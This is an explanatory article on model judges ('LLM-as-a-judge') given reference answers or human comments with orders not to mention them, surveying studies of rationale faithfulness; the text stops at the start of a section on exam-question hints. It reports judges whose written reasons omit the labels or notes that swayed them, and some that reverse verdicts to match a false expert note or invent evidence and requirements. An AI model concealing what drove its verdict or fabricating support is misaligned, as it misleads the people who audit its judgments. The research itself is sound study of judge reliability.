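# Reference comments in judge prompts: does telling a model judge not to mention them keep its reasoning honest?

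## How a model judge works and where a reference enters its prompt

A model judge is a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, that grades text, usually written by another language model. Researchers call this "LLM-as-a-judge" (LLM stands for large language model). The judge reads a question and one or two answers, then returns a verdict, usually with reasons. Whoever writes its prompt (the text the model receives) can include help, such as a sample solution or a person's comments on the answers, and tell the judge not to mention it. People read the judge's reasons to learn why it reached its verdict, but this instruction makes the judge leave out help that may have influenced the verdict.

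Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) set out the standard form of model judging in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*. Human ratings are slow and expensive, and no simple program can grade answers to an open request like "write a travel blog post about Hawaii" against a key. A strong model was a decent substitute for a human rater, since GPT-4's preferences matched human ones more than 80% of the time, about as often as two humans agree.

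Zheng and colleagues described pairwise comparison, where the judge picks the better of two answers or declares a tie, and single-answer grading, where it gives one answer a score. The number of pairs grows with the square of the number of models compared, while absolute scores tend to drift when the judge model changes. A designer can add a reference solution to either format, which they called reference-guided grading.

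### What goes in and what comes out

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) reprints the pairwise prompt from MT-Bench, an 80-question benchmark by Zheng and colleagues. The prompt tells the judge to be impartial, lists what to weigh, including helpfulness, accuracy and depth, and warns against being swayed by the order of the answers, their length or the assistants' names. The user's question and the two answers follow. The judge must write a short explanation before giving its verdict as a single letter.

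In *EnGRICH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the judge takes a question *x* and two answers, *y*ᴬ and *y*ᴮ, and produces a critique *C* and a predicted preference *ŵ* (either A or B). The critique is the judge's rationale, the reasons it gives in its visible output. *CritiqueLLM* (Ke, Wen and colleagues, 2023) adds a fourth input, a reference text *r*, which it omits in its "reference-free" setting. Much of what follows concerns how *C* and *ŵ* change when the prompt includes *r* or something like it.

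The order of a judge's outputs matters because language models write from left to right. A reason written after the choice cannot have contributed to it, and one written before it may or may not have. The MT-Bench prompt asks for reasons before the verdict. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, 2026) asked its judges for a structured record with two fields, the selected response and then a concise reason. Many newer models also write a reasoning trace, a step-by-step text that comes before the final output, that users often never see, and that may not agree with the judge's rationale.

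Judges are most familiar from benchmarks, where a candidate model answers a fixed set of questions and a separate judge scores the answers. Judges also supply rewards in reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour scores highly. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes rubric-based rewards, where a judge assesses an answer on each of several explicit criteria and the training program combines the results into one number. OpenAI has offered developers "graders" that compare an output with a reference answer and return a value from 0 to 1, though it is now retiring them.

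Other developers use judges to produce or clean training data. *From Procedures to Permissions* (2026) generated 4,413 synthetic records of AI agents at work and used the model GLM-5.2 as a judge to screen them. The judge recorded 895 failures for an incorrect or incomplete result and 129 for touching protected files. A second model, GPT-6 Sol, agreed with 91% of the judge's overall decisions on a sample of 100 records, though this agreement doesn't establish that either model is right.

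The value of a judge's rationale depends on how the judge is used. In a benchmark, the rationale helps a person audit the score, and Zheng and colleagues listed explainability as one of the two main benefits of model judges, along with scale. In a reward pipeline, perhaps nobody reads it. When judges write training data, the rationale can itself be the product, because another model will learn to write the same way.

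### Reference answers, comments and gold labels

"Reference" covers several different things in this literature, and they do not give the judge the same kind of help.

A reference answer is a model answer or worked solution to the question. In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) justify giving the judge one by comparing it to a student who cannot answer an exam question and so is a poor choice to mark the exam without an answer key. Even a judge that can solve a problem may misgrade it. Zheng and colleagues saw GPT-4 do this with an elementary maths problem that it solved correctly when asked separately, because the answers it was grading misled it. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) adds that a reference gives the judge a target for correctness and coverage and discourages it from rewarding length alone. References tend to bring judges' grades closer to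 those of human graders.

References can also be wrong. Krumdick and colleagues checked the GPT-4-written references for 40 maths and reasoning questions in MT-Bench and found 15 that were incorrect or inconsistent. One gave the area of a triangle as 0 instead of 3, with the explanation that its three corners lie on a line.

A reference comment is a remark on the particular answers being judged, written by a person or a stronger model that has read them. Such comments are often a by-product of collecting human preferences. The annotators for *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a benchmark for testing judges, compare two responses on relevance, naturalness, truthfulness, safety and overall quality, explain each choice in two or three sentences, and can add a further comment at the end. Writing them is slow, so comments are scarce. In Li and colleagues' training mixture, 12,000 of 60,000 answer pairs came with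 a human critique and the rest had only a preference.

Some comments point to a defect that anyone can check. *CriticEval* (2024) gives the example of an answer that listed *In the Mood* as music from 1920, an error that the reference feedback pointed out. A judge can look up the song's date, or at least compare the claim with what it learned in training. Other comments state a preference. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) quotes an annotator who wrote that a message meant to comfort a friend who had lost a job "lacks genuine empathy". With no fact to look up, a judge can reread the message and come to share the annotator's opinion, or defer to it, and these are hard to tell apart from outside. Some comments fall between the two kinds. Another annotator in the same paper charged an answer with "historical inaccuracies" for blaming the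 French Revolution mainly on Louis XVI's weakness, which is partly a matter of interpretation.

The gold label is the verdict that the experimenters treat as correct, and it normally stays outside the prompt. For example, *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) measures a judge's accuracy by how often it agrees with reference judgments. Li and colleagues store the gold preference separately from the human critique, which makes sense because a label in the prompt would give the judge the verdict without any reasons for it. In principle, a comment gives the judge reasons and lets it reach its own verdict, but a comment such as "A is clearly better" only states the verdict, as a label would.

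### Why anyone would want the reference kept out of sight

It may look odd to hand a judge useful material and then forbid it to say so. The motives are mostly practical.

Ke and colleagues wanted to train a smaller judge that would often have no reference. They first had GPT-4 write critiques with a reference, since those are more specific. Then they had it revise the critiques to remove direct comparisons with the reference but keep the informative content. Critiques full of phrases like "unlike the reference" would be bad training text for a judge that must also work when it has no reference.

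The prompt in *UltraFeedback* (2023) tells the model to act as a teacher whose feedback should help a student think, so it forbids the model to give away the reference answer. Another reason for such a ban is that a rationale that keeps citing the annotator's notes is of little use to a reader who never saw them.

A non-mention instruction tells the judge not to mention the reference. It is meant to prevent explicit leakage, which is output that refers to the reference, as in "as the reference notes". Content leakage is output that includes points from the reference without attribution. Ke and colleagues' whole aim was to produce content leakage.

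### An invented case

The following prompt is made up, but it has the parts described so far.

> Below are a document and two summaries of it. Decide which summary is better, A or B, and give your reasons.
>
> Document: The town council voted on Tuesday to close the Mill Lane swimming pool, which needs repairs costing £2 million. Residents have started a petition to keep it open.
>
> Summary A: The council will close the Mill Lane pool, which needs £2 million of repairs.
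>
> Summary B: On 14 March the council voted to close the Mill Lane pool, which needs £2 million of repairs. Residents have started a petition to save it.
>
> Human comment: B invents a date.
>
> Take the human comment into account, but do not mention it in your reasons.

The judge can verify that the comment is correct because the document gives only "Tuesday". But B is the fuller summary, since A leaves out the petition. A judge that missed the date could reasonably prefer B.

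Suppose the judge picks B without the last two lines of the prompt, because B covers the petition. With those lines, it picks A and writes, "Summary A is more concise." This is true, but it is a poor explanation of the verdict, because A was just as concise when the judge picked B. The comment changed between the two runs.

The property missing here is usually called faithfulness. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) uses Jacovi and Goldberg's (2020) definition, under which a faithful explanation aligns with the model's true reasoning process. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) describes faithfulness as whether models accurately verbalise the factors that influence their outputs. A judge's explanation is therefore faithful if it reports the factors that actually produced the verdict.

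Faithfulness is separate from correctness. Wang and colleagues compared judges' critiques with human ones and found that 20–30% of correct verdicts came with flawed critiques, which were either false or focused on trivia. A flawed critique could still be faithful if it reported the reasons that led to the verdict. The Mill Lane judge has the opposite fault, since it made a sound observation that did not determine its verdict.

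### Did the verdict move, did the reasons move, and did the judge disclose it?

It helps to ask separately whether the comment changed the verdict, whether it changed the reasons, and whether the judge disclosed its influence. Disclosure means a statement that the comment affected the decision, not just a mention of the comment.

A reference can change a judge's stated reasons without changing its verdict, and vice versa. A judge that already preferred A might keep its verdict and add the invented date to its list of complaints. Or it might change its verdict while its rationale still discusses concision.

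Marioriyad and colleagues have one measure for the first question and one for the third. They label the answers, for example marking one as an expert's work, and then swap the labels without changing the answers. Their verdict shift rate is the share of verdicts that change under the swap, and their cue acknowledgment rate is how often the written reasons refer to the label. Neither measure addresses the second question, which requires comparing the rationales from both runs to see which points are new.

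The second question matters most for comments that name a real defect. Suppose the Mill Lane judge picks A and writes, "B gives a date that does not appear in the document." The reason is true and may well have decided the verdict, and the judge has obeyed the order not to mention the comment. But it has left out that the comment pointed out the date. Zaman and Srivastava would probably call this explanation incomplete at worst, since they argue that silence about a prompt's influence does not by itself prove unfaithfulness. The omission does no harm to a reader who only wants to know which summary to trust, but it will mislead one who wants to know whether this judge can catch invented dates, because a human caught this one.

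A reader has less to check when the comment states a preference. If the annotator wrote "B sounds stiff" and the judge then complained of B's stiff tone, the reader would count two opinions, though the judge may only be repeating the annotator's.

### The hint experiment

Finding out whether the comment had any influence requires running the judge with and without it. Hint experiments use the same logic. Young credits them to Turpin and colleagues (2023), who added features to prompts that favoured a particular answer, such as a suggestion from a supposed authority, and checked whether the model's explanation mentioned them. In a typical later version, Zaman and Srivastava first record the model's answer to a multiple-choice question. They then ask again, adding a line that a Stanford professor favours one of the other options, which they pick at random. If the model switches to that option,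 the hint is the likely cause, and they check whether the explanation mentions it.

A reference comment in a judge's prompt is a hint in this sense. But unlike the professor's opinion, which carries no evidence about the question, "B invents a date" is meant to inform the judge and should change its verdict if the comment is right. Nobody appears to have published a hint experiment that varies both the comment and the instruction not to mention it in a judge's prompt, so any conclusion about the Mill Lane case is an inference from experiments on one or the other.

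## How a reference changes the verdict and the stated reasons

Several experiments vary only the reference, usually to test whether it makes judges more accurate. They show how much a reference can change a verdict and, less often, how it affects the stated reasons.

### When the judge does not know the answer

Krumdick and colleagues had human annotators mark 1,200 model responses as correct or incorrect. The questions came from MT-Bench, with its faulty references repaired, and from a new set of 160 business and finance questions with reference answers written by experts. Five models judged the responses with no reference, with the judge's own reference, or with a human reference. The judges also answered the questions, so the results can be split by whether a judge knew the answer.

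The table shows how closely three of the judges agreed with the human annotators, measured by Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The judges graded answers both one at a time and in pairs, and these figures come from the format with the higher agreement.

| Judge | Could it answer the question? | No reference | Own reference | Human reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
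| GPT-4o | Yes | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| GPT-4o | No | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Yes | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | No | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.92 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Yes | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | No | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.63 |

A human reference helped GPT-4o a little on questions it could answer itself. On questions it couldn't answer, its verdicts were poor without a reference, but a human reference made them almost as good as on the questions it could answer. A reference GPT-4o wrote itself didn't help there and may have done harm, since it gave the judge its own wrong answer as the key. On the questions each model couldn't answer, Qwen 2.5 7B, a much smaller model, did twice as well with a human reference as GPT-4o did without one, though the two sets of questions were different.

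Part of this improvement comes from the study's design. The annotators were told to grade only against the reference, even where they thought it was wrong. A judge given the same human reference would therefore have agreed with them more even if the reference had been bad. This weakens the case that references make judges more accurate, but not the case that they change verdicts, which is what matters here.

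Without a reference answer, judges tend to be too generous. Kranti and Vajjala (2026), in *LLM Judges Can Be Too Generous When There Is No Reference Answer*, tested judges in three languages and found that they gave too much credit to incorrect answers. Adding the reference reversed up to 85% of the correct-or-incorrect decisions in some settings, though the typical effect was smaller. On the subset with human annotations, the changes generally agreed with the human judgments. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) reports a similar pattern for scores. Its 12 judges gave ratings that clustered near the top of the scale and varied between runs on the same response. The paper attributes this to most responses looking strong in isolation.

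Including a reference may do little, however, if the prompt doesn't explain how to use it. In *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains*, Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 11 open models choose between pairs of answers from five datasets, and measured how often their choices matched those of human annotators. GPT-4o wrote the references. Adding a reference to two existing prompts raised average accuracy only from 72.3% to 74.0% and from 72.5% to 74.8%. Shi and colleagues also wrote their own prompt, which told the judge to check facts against the reference, consider how closely each answer matched it, and mark down material that went beyond it. This prompt reached 79.1%, compared with 73.7% for their best prompt without a reference.

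Weaker judges gained the most. Mistral Nemo rose from 63.7% to 73.2%, while Llama 3.1 70B, already at 85.6%, gained 0.3 points and Qwen 2.5 14B lost about a point. The judges also agreed with one another more often, in 81.4% of cases, up from 76.6%. Because all 11 consulted the same text, they would all have picked up its quirks, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

Another prompt in the same study told the judge only to decide which answer was more similar to the reference, and the judge scored 77.7%, not far below the best result. So a judge can get most of the benefit of a reference by matching texts. If it chose an answer for its similarity to the reference but cited clarity and depth instead, its rationale would be unfaithful even if the answer were clear and deep. We don't know whether that happened here, because Shi and colleagues' main prompt asked only for the choice.

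### When the reference contradicts the judge

In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) tested what a judge does when it believes the reference is wrong. They took short factual questions from four datasets and replaced the correct references with incorrect ones. Each question had the original reference, a swapped one, and two candidate answers written as full sentences, one matching each reference. For example, one question asks for Mowgli's main enemy in *The Jungle Book*. The original reference is Shere Khan, and the swapped one is Bing Russell, who has no connection with the story.

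Each judge graded both candidates against both references. It was told to grade against the reference it received, so "Bing Russell" counts as correct when that is the reference. Lee and colleagues computed accuracy separately for original and swapped references, averaging over the matching and mismatched candidates. The difference between the two accuracies measures how far a judge departs from a reference it disagrees with.

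Some judges' accuracy fell sharply when the reference was swapped. On SciQ, a set of science questions, GPT-4o scored 98.5% with the original references and 49.8% when each was replaced with another answer drawn at random from the same dataset. The second score was near 50% because GPT-4o rejected most candidates, not because it was guessing. It correctly rejected 85.5% of the candidates that conflicted with the swapped reference but accepted only 14.0% of those that matched it. Qwen 2.5 72B also made the opposite error, accepting the real answer about 77% of the time when the reference contradicted it.

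GPT-5, the newest of the 13 judges, hardly changed (97.6% to 95.3%). Size alone doesn't explain the difference between judges, since some larger models did worse than smaller ones in the same family. Training a model to reason at length may help. On the same test, the ordinary version of Qwen 3 30B fell to 49.3%, while the version that writes a reasoning trace fell only to 85.2%. But asking GPT-4o to reason step by step widened its gap on SciQ from 48.7 points to 66.2. Explicitly telling it to rely only on the reference narrowed the gap to 34.1 points, which is still large for such a clear instruction.

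Lee and colleagues attribute the gap to the judges' prior knowledge, and their evidence is decent. The gap almost vanished when they chose a swapped reference that matched what the judge would have answered, so the judges could follow the procedure well enough. It was also smaller on questions about fast-changing facts, where a model's beliefs are presumably weaker, and larger when the swapped-in name was famous.

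This fits with the results of Krumdick and colleagues. A judge that can't answer the question itself relies on the reference, while one that is confident in its own answer may keep it. A wrong reference is also more likely to mislead a judge if it is plausible. Krumdick and colleagues found that references with incorrect information led judges to reject correct answers, while reference answers to unrelated questions did not. In Lee and colleagues' experiment, most judges followed a plausible wrong answer more readily than a random one.

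In the swapped condition, "accuracy" measures how often the judge follows the reference. A judge that refuses to accept Bing Russell as Mowgli's enemy is marked wrong, though few people would want it to accept that answer. Following the reference is the right standard when it contains something the judge can't know, such as last week's election result, but perhaps not when it comes from an annotator who may have been careless from fatigue.

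None of these experiments used comments on the answers, so applying their results to comments is an inference. A judge can check "B invents a date" against the document without relying on the annotator or its own priors. A judge with a strong prior about the French Revolution might discount a comment about "historical inaccuracies". It would discount a complaint about tone least, since it probably has no strong prior that the complaint contradicts. If so, annotators would have the most influence where their comments are hardest to verify.

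### What happens to the reasons

There is much less evidence about how a reference changes a judge's stated reasons than about how it changes verdicts, which are easier to count. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) provides some by varying what a judge could see while it looked for errors. In one case, an assistant had retrieved three passages about the cost of adding a second floor to a house, then told the user that they didn't settle the question. A judge that saw only this answer found nothing wrong with it in three separate runs. When the same judge also saw the passages, it flagged the answer and gave as its reason that passage 1 contained a price range.

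A reference can also lead a judge to give bad reasons. Kumar and colleagues measured precision, the share of a judge's complaints that identify a real defect. Seeing the original article made a judge's complaints about news summaries more precise, but adding a correct reference summary removed 82% of that gain. The judge did no better with only the reference than with neither. A reference did help on questions with a single right answer.

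The likely cause is that a news article has many acceptable summaries, and the judge treats differences from the reference as faults. If the prompt in the Mill Lane case had included a good reference summary that left out the petition, a judge might have criticized B for mentioning it, even though that detail is true and in the document. Shi and colleagues found that references raised judges' accuracy in choosing between summaries from 71.0% to 74.5%. This is compatible with what Kumar and colleagues found, because a judge can pick the better of two summaries and still give complaints that are partly false.

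Judges that overrule a reference tend to say so in their reasoning. Lee and colleagues read 50 of GPT-4o's written explanations from cases where step-by-step reasoning had turned a correct verdict into an incorrect one. In all 50, GPT-4o explicitly set the reference aside based on its own knowledge. In the Mowgli example, it wrote that the reference entity was incorrect and named Shere Khan instead. Krumdick and colleagues saw the same behaviour in GPT-4o, even though their prompt stated that the reference is always correct. When one reference swapped the definitions of two kinds of retirement product, GPT-4o listed the reference's errors and passed the answer anyway.

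Those rationales mention the reference and include the judge's assessment of it. But in all these cases the judge disagreed with the reference and had to explain why it was departing from its instructions, so they don't show that judges disclose references in general. A judge that accepts a reference has no departure to explain, and the reference's influence may show only as content leakage.

### An experiment on labels

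Tapwal, Kumar and Maple tried to measure changes in the reasons directly. Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, used labels instead of references, and asked whether a judge's verdict and explanation stay the same when the labels change and the texts do not. They call this property cue invariance and define it with two equations:

Pr(*r* | *X*, *C*) = Pr(*r* | *X*)

E[φ(*e*) | *X*, *C*] = E[φ(*e*) | *X*]

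Here *X* is the fixed text (the document and its summaries), *C* is the cue, *r* is the judge's ranking and *e* is its explanation. The first equation requires each ranking to have the same probability with the cue as without it. In the second, φ is any measurable property of an explanation, such as its length or how assertive it sounds, and E is the average. The explanations may vary, but adding the cue must not change the average of φ.

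These demands are reasonable for a cue that carries no evidence, but not for a comment like "B invents a date", which should inform the judge. Cue invariance could still serve as a test for comments with the evidence removed, such as "A is clearly better".

The judges were five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters: Gemma 2, Llama 3.1, Mistral, Qwen 2.5 and Zephyr. These are small by the standards of 2026. In most of the experiments, one language model wrote both summaries of a document as paraphrases of each other, so that neither should win. Two people who checked 100 pairs called 94 and 92 of them ties. The prompt could label one summary as the work of a language model ("LLM") and the other as the work of a traditional extractive program ("TradML"), which builds a summary by copying sentences from the document. There were five conditions:

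- **Blind:** the judge sees no labels.
- **Truth:** it sees the correct labels.
- **Flip:** it sees the labels the wrong way round.
- **Placebo:** it sees a credible badge that carries no information.
- **Reveal-After:** it judges with flipped labels, then sees the correct ones and may revise its verdict.

"Correct" is a loose term here. When the same model wrote both summaries, calling either one traditional is false, so Truth and Flip differ only in which summary gets which label.

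To measure changes in the reasons, Tapwal and colleagues took the cases in which a judge reached the same verdict under Flip as under Blind and compared the two explanations. A program turns each explanation into a list of numbers, known as an embedding, that represents its meaning. The cosine of the angle between two embeddings is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when they are opposite. The distance between explanations *x* and *y* is

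δ(*x*, *y*) = (1 − cos(*x*, *y*)) / 2

which runs from 0 for identical explanations to 1 for opposite ones. Averaging δ over the cases gives what the paper calls explanation drift. It is a sensible design, because with texts and verdict both fixed, any systematic change in the explanation must come from the labels. It answers one of the questions left open in the Mill Lane case, whether the reasons moved even though the verdict did not.

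### Writing the evidence down first

The ordinary prompt in this study asked for a verdict followed by two to four sentences of explanation, so the explanation could not affect the verdict. A second prompt told the judge to consider accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency. Tapwal and colleagues say this prompt makes the judge work through the criteria before deciding, but the output format they print still puts the verdict before the explanation.

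The proposed remedy, Proof-Before-Preference, requires the judge to write notes on each summary under the four criteria, quoting the passage that supports each note, before it gives a verdict. The notes are then locked, so the judge can't edit them or add evidence. Using only the notes, it scores each summary from 0 to 5 on each criterion. The total scores determine the ranking, which the judge justifies in one sentence that refers to the notes.

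In Reveal-After, judges with the ordinary prompt revised 76–85% of their verdicts after seeing the correct labels. The four criteria barely changed this (76–82%), but with locked notes the judges revised only 5–22%.

Locking also led judges to call most pairs ties, as the human checkers had. In the Blind condition, they declared ties in 82–94% of cases, and labels barely changed this. With the criteria alone, the tie rate started at 71–84% but fell to 8–22% once judges saw labels described as correct. With the ordinary prompt, judges never called the paraphrases a tie, although the output format allowed it.

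### Do the numbers hold up?

The paper's main claim is that ordinary judges follow labels and then write explanations that fit, but its raw counts don't show this clearly. The table gives how many times out of 1,000 each judge preferred summary 1 with the ordinary prompt.

| Judge | Blind | Truth | Flip | Placebo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 540 | 1,000 | 800 | 960 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 470 | 860 | 760 | 680 |
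| Mistral 7B | 550 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 460 | 750 | 750 | 230 |
| Zephyr 7B | 510 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 920 |

Summary 1 carries the "LLM" label under Truth. If the judges were following that label, they should have moved to summary 2 when the labels switched under Flip, but none did. Mistral and Zephyr chose summary 1 every time in both conditions. The paper describes the Flip result in one place as strong anchoring to a misleading label and in another as a shift away from that label.

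The judges may prefer whichever summary comes first, a known weakness of model judges. That would explain the Mistral and Zephyr results only if the labels somehow triggered the preference, because both judges split almost evenly without them. Tapwal and colleagues also state that they randomised the order of the summaries. If they did, and if the counts follow the summaries and not their positions, a preference for the first one would have produced counts near 500. Qwen's swing to summary 2 under Placebo doesn't fit a simple position preference either. Alternatively, the flipped labels may never have reached the prompt as intended. The published counts aren't enough to distinguish between these explanations.

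The revision rates are just as hard to reconcile. Mistral chose summary 1 in all 1,000 cases under Flip, then revised 76% of those verdicts when shown the correct labels. Each revision must have moved it away from summary 1, which it had also chosen every time when the labels were correct from the start. This could happen if a small model treats any correction as a sign that its first answer was wrong. In that case the 76–85% would measure how easily these models change their answers when corrected, not how attached they are to a label.

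A similar caution applies to locking, because a judge that calls nearly everything a tie has few preferences to change, so some of its stability comes from the ties. But ties can also turn into preferences. Gemma preferred one summary in only 77 of 1,000 cases under Flip but revised 22% of its verdicts, so at least 143 of the revised verdicts were originally ties.

The least believable figures are those for explanation drift, which was about 0.75–0.81 for every judge. By the paper's formula, the cosine similarity is 1 − 2δ, where δ is the drift, so these figures imply cosines between −0.50 and −0.62. Two explanations of the same verdict on the same pair of summaries would have to be nearly opposite in meaning. Even two unrelated texts should give a drift of only about 0.5. When Tapwal and colleagues padded one summary with redundant text or rewrote it in a more confident tone, the same measure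 gave 0.08–0.28, even though the summaries had changed in those tests. The paper may have mistakenly reported similarities as distances for the larger figures. If so, 0.75–0.81 would be unremarkable and would mean that the explanations changed rather little.

A second measure of the reasons is how often an explanation's embedding is closer to a description of the favoured label than to a description of the other label. Mistral scored highest, at about 0.43, so more than half of its explanations were closer to the other label, yet the paper describes this score as strong alignment with the favoured one. Without a figure for the Blind condition, it is hard to know what to compare any of these scores with.

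The paper states that it gives no confidence intervals. With 1,000 cases per condition, sampling error is about three percentage points at most, so the large shifts in the table are not due to chance. Intervals would be more useful for the small effects under locking, where some ratios are based on about a dozen changed verdicts. They wouldn't resolve the contradictions. The paper's breakdowns also don't always match its counts. By the counts, Mistral's preference for summary 1 rose by 45 percentage points from Blind to Flip, but the breakdown gives 25.

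The study supports only fairly narrow conclusions. Labels with no evidential value appear to have changed small judges' verdicts by a lot, in a direction the labels don't explain. Judges that wrote quoted evidence first were much steadier. It is also plausible that this locking helps because it puts the reasons before the verdict. The claim that judges' explanations changed while their verdicts stayed the same still needs a new measurement. The study also didn't count how often judges admitted to using the labels.

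Locking the notes doesn't hide the cue from the judge. The printed prompt for Proof-Before-Preference shows the labels from the beginning, so they could influence the notes before the judge locks them. A human comment would be worse, because the judge could copy "B invents a date" into its notes, quote the relevant sentence of the summary as evidence and lock the note. Every later step would then accurately cite notes whose content came from the annotator.

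A designer could avoid this by having the judge write its notes before it sees the comment, without letting it edit them later. The notes would record the points the judge made unaided, whether or not it later mentioned the comment. Any point that appeared only afterwards would probably have come from the comment, though a second look at the answers can also produce new points. Nobody seems to have tried this with reference comments.

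## How often models disclose a hint when nothing forbids it

An instruction not to mention a comment can only remove disclosures that the judge would otherwise have made, so the reader loses little if judges seldom disclose what influenced them even when nothing forbids it. Nobody appears to have measured how often judges disclose reference comments without such an instruction. The baseline therefore has to come from other kinds of hint, for which disclosure rates range from zero to about 90%.

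### Labels on the answers

Mari Oriyad, Rohban and Soleymani, in *The Silent Judge*, asked GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash to choose the better answer in 100 pairs from each of two datasets. ELI5 contains explanations that Reddit users wrote for people new to a subject, and LitBench contains short pieces of creative writing. The researchers labelled the answers with a supposed source (an expert, a human, a language model or unknown) or a supposed date (1950 or 2025). Both judges favoured answers with the newer date. They also preferred experts to other humans, humans to language models, and language models to unknown sources. When giving their reasons, the judges discussed the content of the answers and almost never mentioned the labels.

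Marioriyad and colleagues, who include the same three researchers, ran the larger version with six judges, again on 100 pairs from each dataset. They added labels for the author's age, gender, ethnicity and education. Each label was a sentence placed after the two answers, such as "Response 1 was written recently (in 2025)." They asked the judge to pick the better answer and briefly explain why it is better, and didn't tell it to ignore the labels or not to mention them.

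The table shows some of their results. A positive shift means the judge favoured the newer date, the educated author or the human source. For ethnicity, a negative shift means the judge slightly favoured the author labelled white.

| Judge | Texts | Label | Shift (points) | Reasons that mention the label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Factual | Date | 30 | 0% |
| Qwen3 235B | Factual | Date | 32 | 57% |
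| Qwen3 235B | Creative | Date | 29 | 5% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | Creative | Date | 71 | 0% |
| Qwen3 235B | Creative | Education | 74 | 13% |
| Gemma 3 27B | Creative | Source | 45 | 1.5% |
| Qwen3 235B | Factual | Ethnicity | −3 | 46% |

Marioriyad and colleagues give two conflicting definitions of the shift. In their text, it is the share of verdicts that change when the labels are swapped. In their table captions, it is how often the judge picks the first answer when that answer has the newer date, minus how often it picks the first answer when the other answer has it. The figures in the tables must use the second definition, because some are negative and a share can't be.

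The published figures are net shifts, so they give only the minimum number of verdicts that changed. Suppose that swapping the dates changed 50 of 100 verdicts, with 40 going to whichever answer had the newer date and 10 to whichever had the older one. The table would show 30. The small shifts for gender, between −6 and 4, could mean that gender had no effect or that its effects cancelled out.

The zeros in the last column are easy to interpret. Claude 3 Haiku never mentioned a date, even though its choice between two stories depended on the supposed date in at least 71 of 100 pairs. The high figures are harder to interpret because the researchers counted mentions across all verdicts, not just the ones that changed. Qwen3 mentioned the date in 57% of its reasons for factual answers, and the date changed at least 32% of its verdicts, but the mentions and the changes could in principle have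 occurred in entirely different pairs.

A reason can also mention a label without disclosing that it influenced the judgment. Qwen3 mentioned the author's ethnicity in 46% of its reasons on the factual set while showing almost no net preference. It may have mentioned the label only to dismiss it or to describe the answer. The share of reasons that disclose a label's influence is therefore at most the share that mention the label, and probably lower.

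Judges mentioned labels much less often for creative writing (2% on average, against 10% for factual answers), even though the average shift was larger (23 points against 18). Perhaps judges mention a label mainly when it makes a respectable reason. For example, it sounds sensible to prefer a newer explanation of a scientific topic because it reflects current knowledge, but not to prefer a story because it dates from 2025. That can't be the whole explanation, since two of the judges often mentioned ethnicity, which is not a respectable reason for any preference here.

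The prompt may also explain some of the low disclosure rates. It asked why the chosen answer was better, not what influenced the choice, so a judge that took the question literally would discuss the answer's content. Most judge prompts in practice ask the same question, so the low rates are still a fair guide to how often ordinary rationales would disclose a hint.

### Are newer judges any different?

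The models in these two studies are now old, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Haiku, which date from 2024. Their successors don't seem much harder to sway. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) reports twelve tests of bias in judges, including answer order and appeals to authority. The median of five judges from 2026 changed 9.7 of every 100 verdicts beyond what chance would produce, compared with 8.7 for GPT-4o and 14.0 for the older GPT-3.5 Turbo. These figures don't show whether newer judges are more candid about why their verdicts changed.

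Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded but Not Immune*, tested something much closer to a reference comment. Their judges decide whether an AI agent has completed a task, and can run code, query databases and open files to check. The researchers added a note claiming that a domain expert had already reviewed the work. If the judge had originally passed the work, the note said the expert was confident that it failed some of the requirements. If the judge had failed it, the note said it met them all. For each task, the judge gave three verdicts without the note and three with it, and the researchers compared the majority verdicts.

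The false note overturned up to 40% of correct verdicts, depending on the judge and the dataset. Claude Sonnet 4.6 lost 18% of its correct verdicts across the five datasets. Even a remark whose supposed author admitted to only skimming the work flipped about one correct verdict in ten.

Brown and colleagues then had three language models compare each of these flipped runs with the same judge's run without the note. In 67–75% of cases, the two Claude judges investigated as before, reached the right conclusion in their own words, and then reversed their verdict to match the note. In one example, the judge confirmed that all 200 rows of a database had moved to their new location but still failed the agent. A careful reader of that record could see that something other than the evidence had decided the verdict, even if the judge didn't say what.

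Other flips would be harder to notice because the written reasons agree with the verdict and give no sign that the note mattered. Sometimes the judge made up evidence, or invented a requirement that the task didn't contain, to support the verdict in the note. Sometimes it stopped looking as soon as it found something that agreed with the note. The two open-weight judges, Qwen3 235B and GPT-OSS-120B, did both more often than the Claude judges. This classification covers how the judge went wrong but not whether it credited the note, so it doesn't give a disclosure rate.

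A note asserting that a fault was present also moved Sonnet 4.6 far more than one asking it to check for that fault. By that standard, "B invents a date" is a strong comment, and "check whether B's date is in the document" would be a milder way to give the same information.

### Hints in exam questions

The most careful measurements of disclosure rates come from experiments on models answering multiple-choice questions rather than judging. Unlike the label studies, these experiments count only cases where the hint changed the answer.

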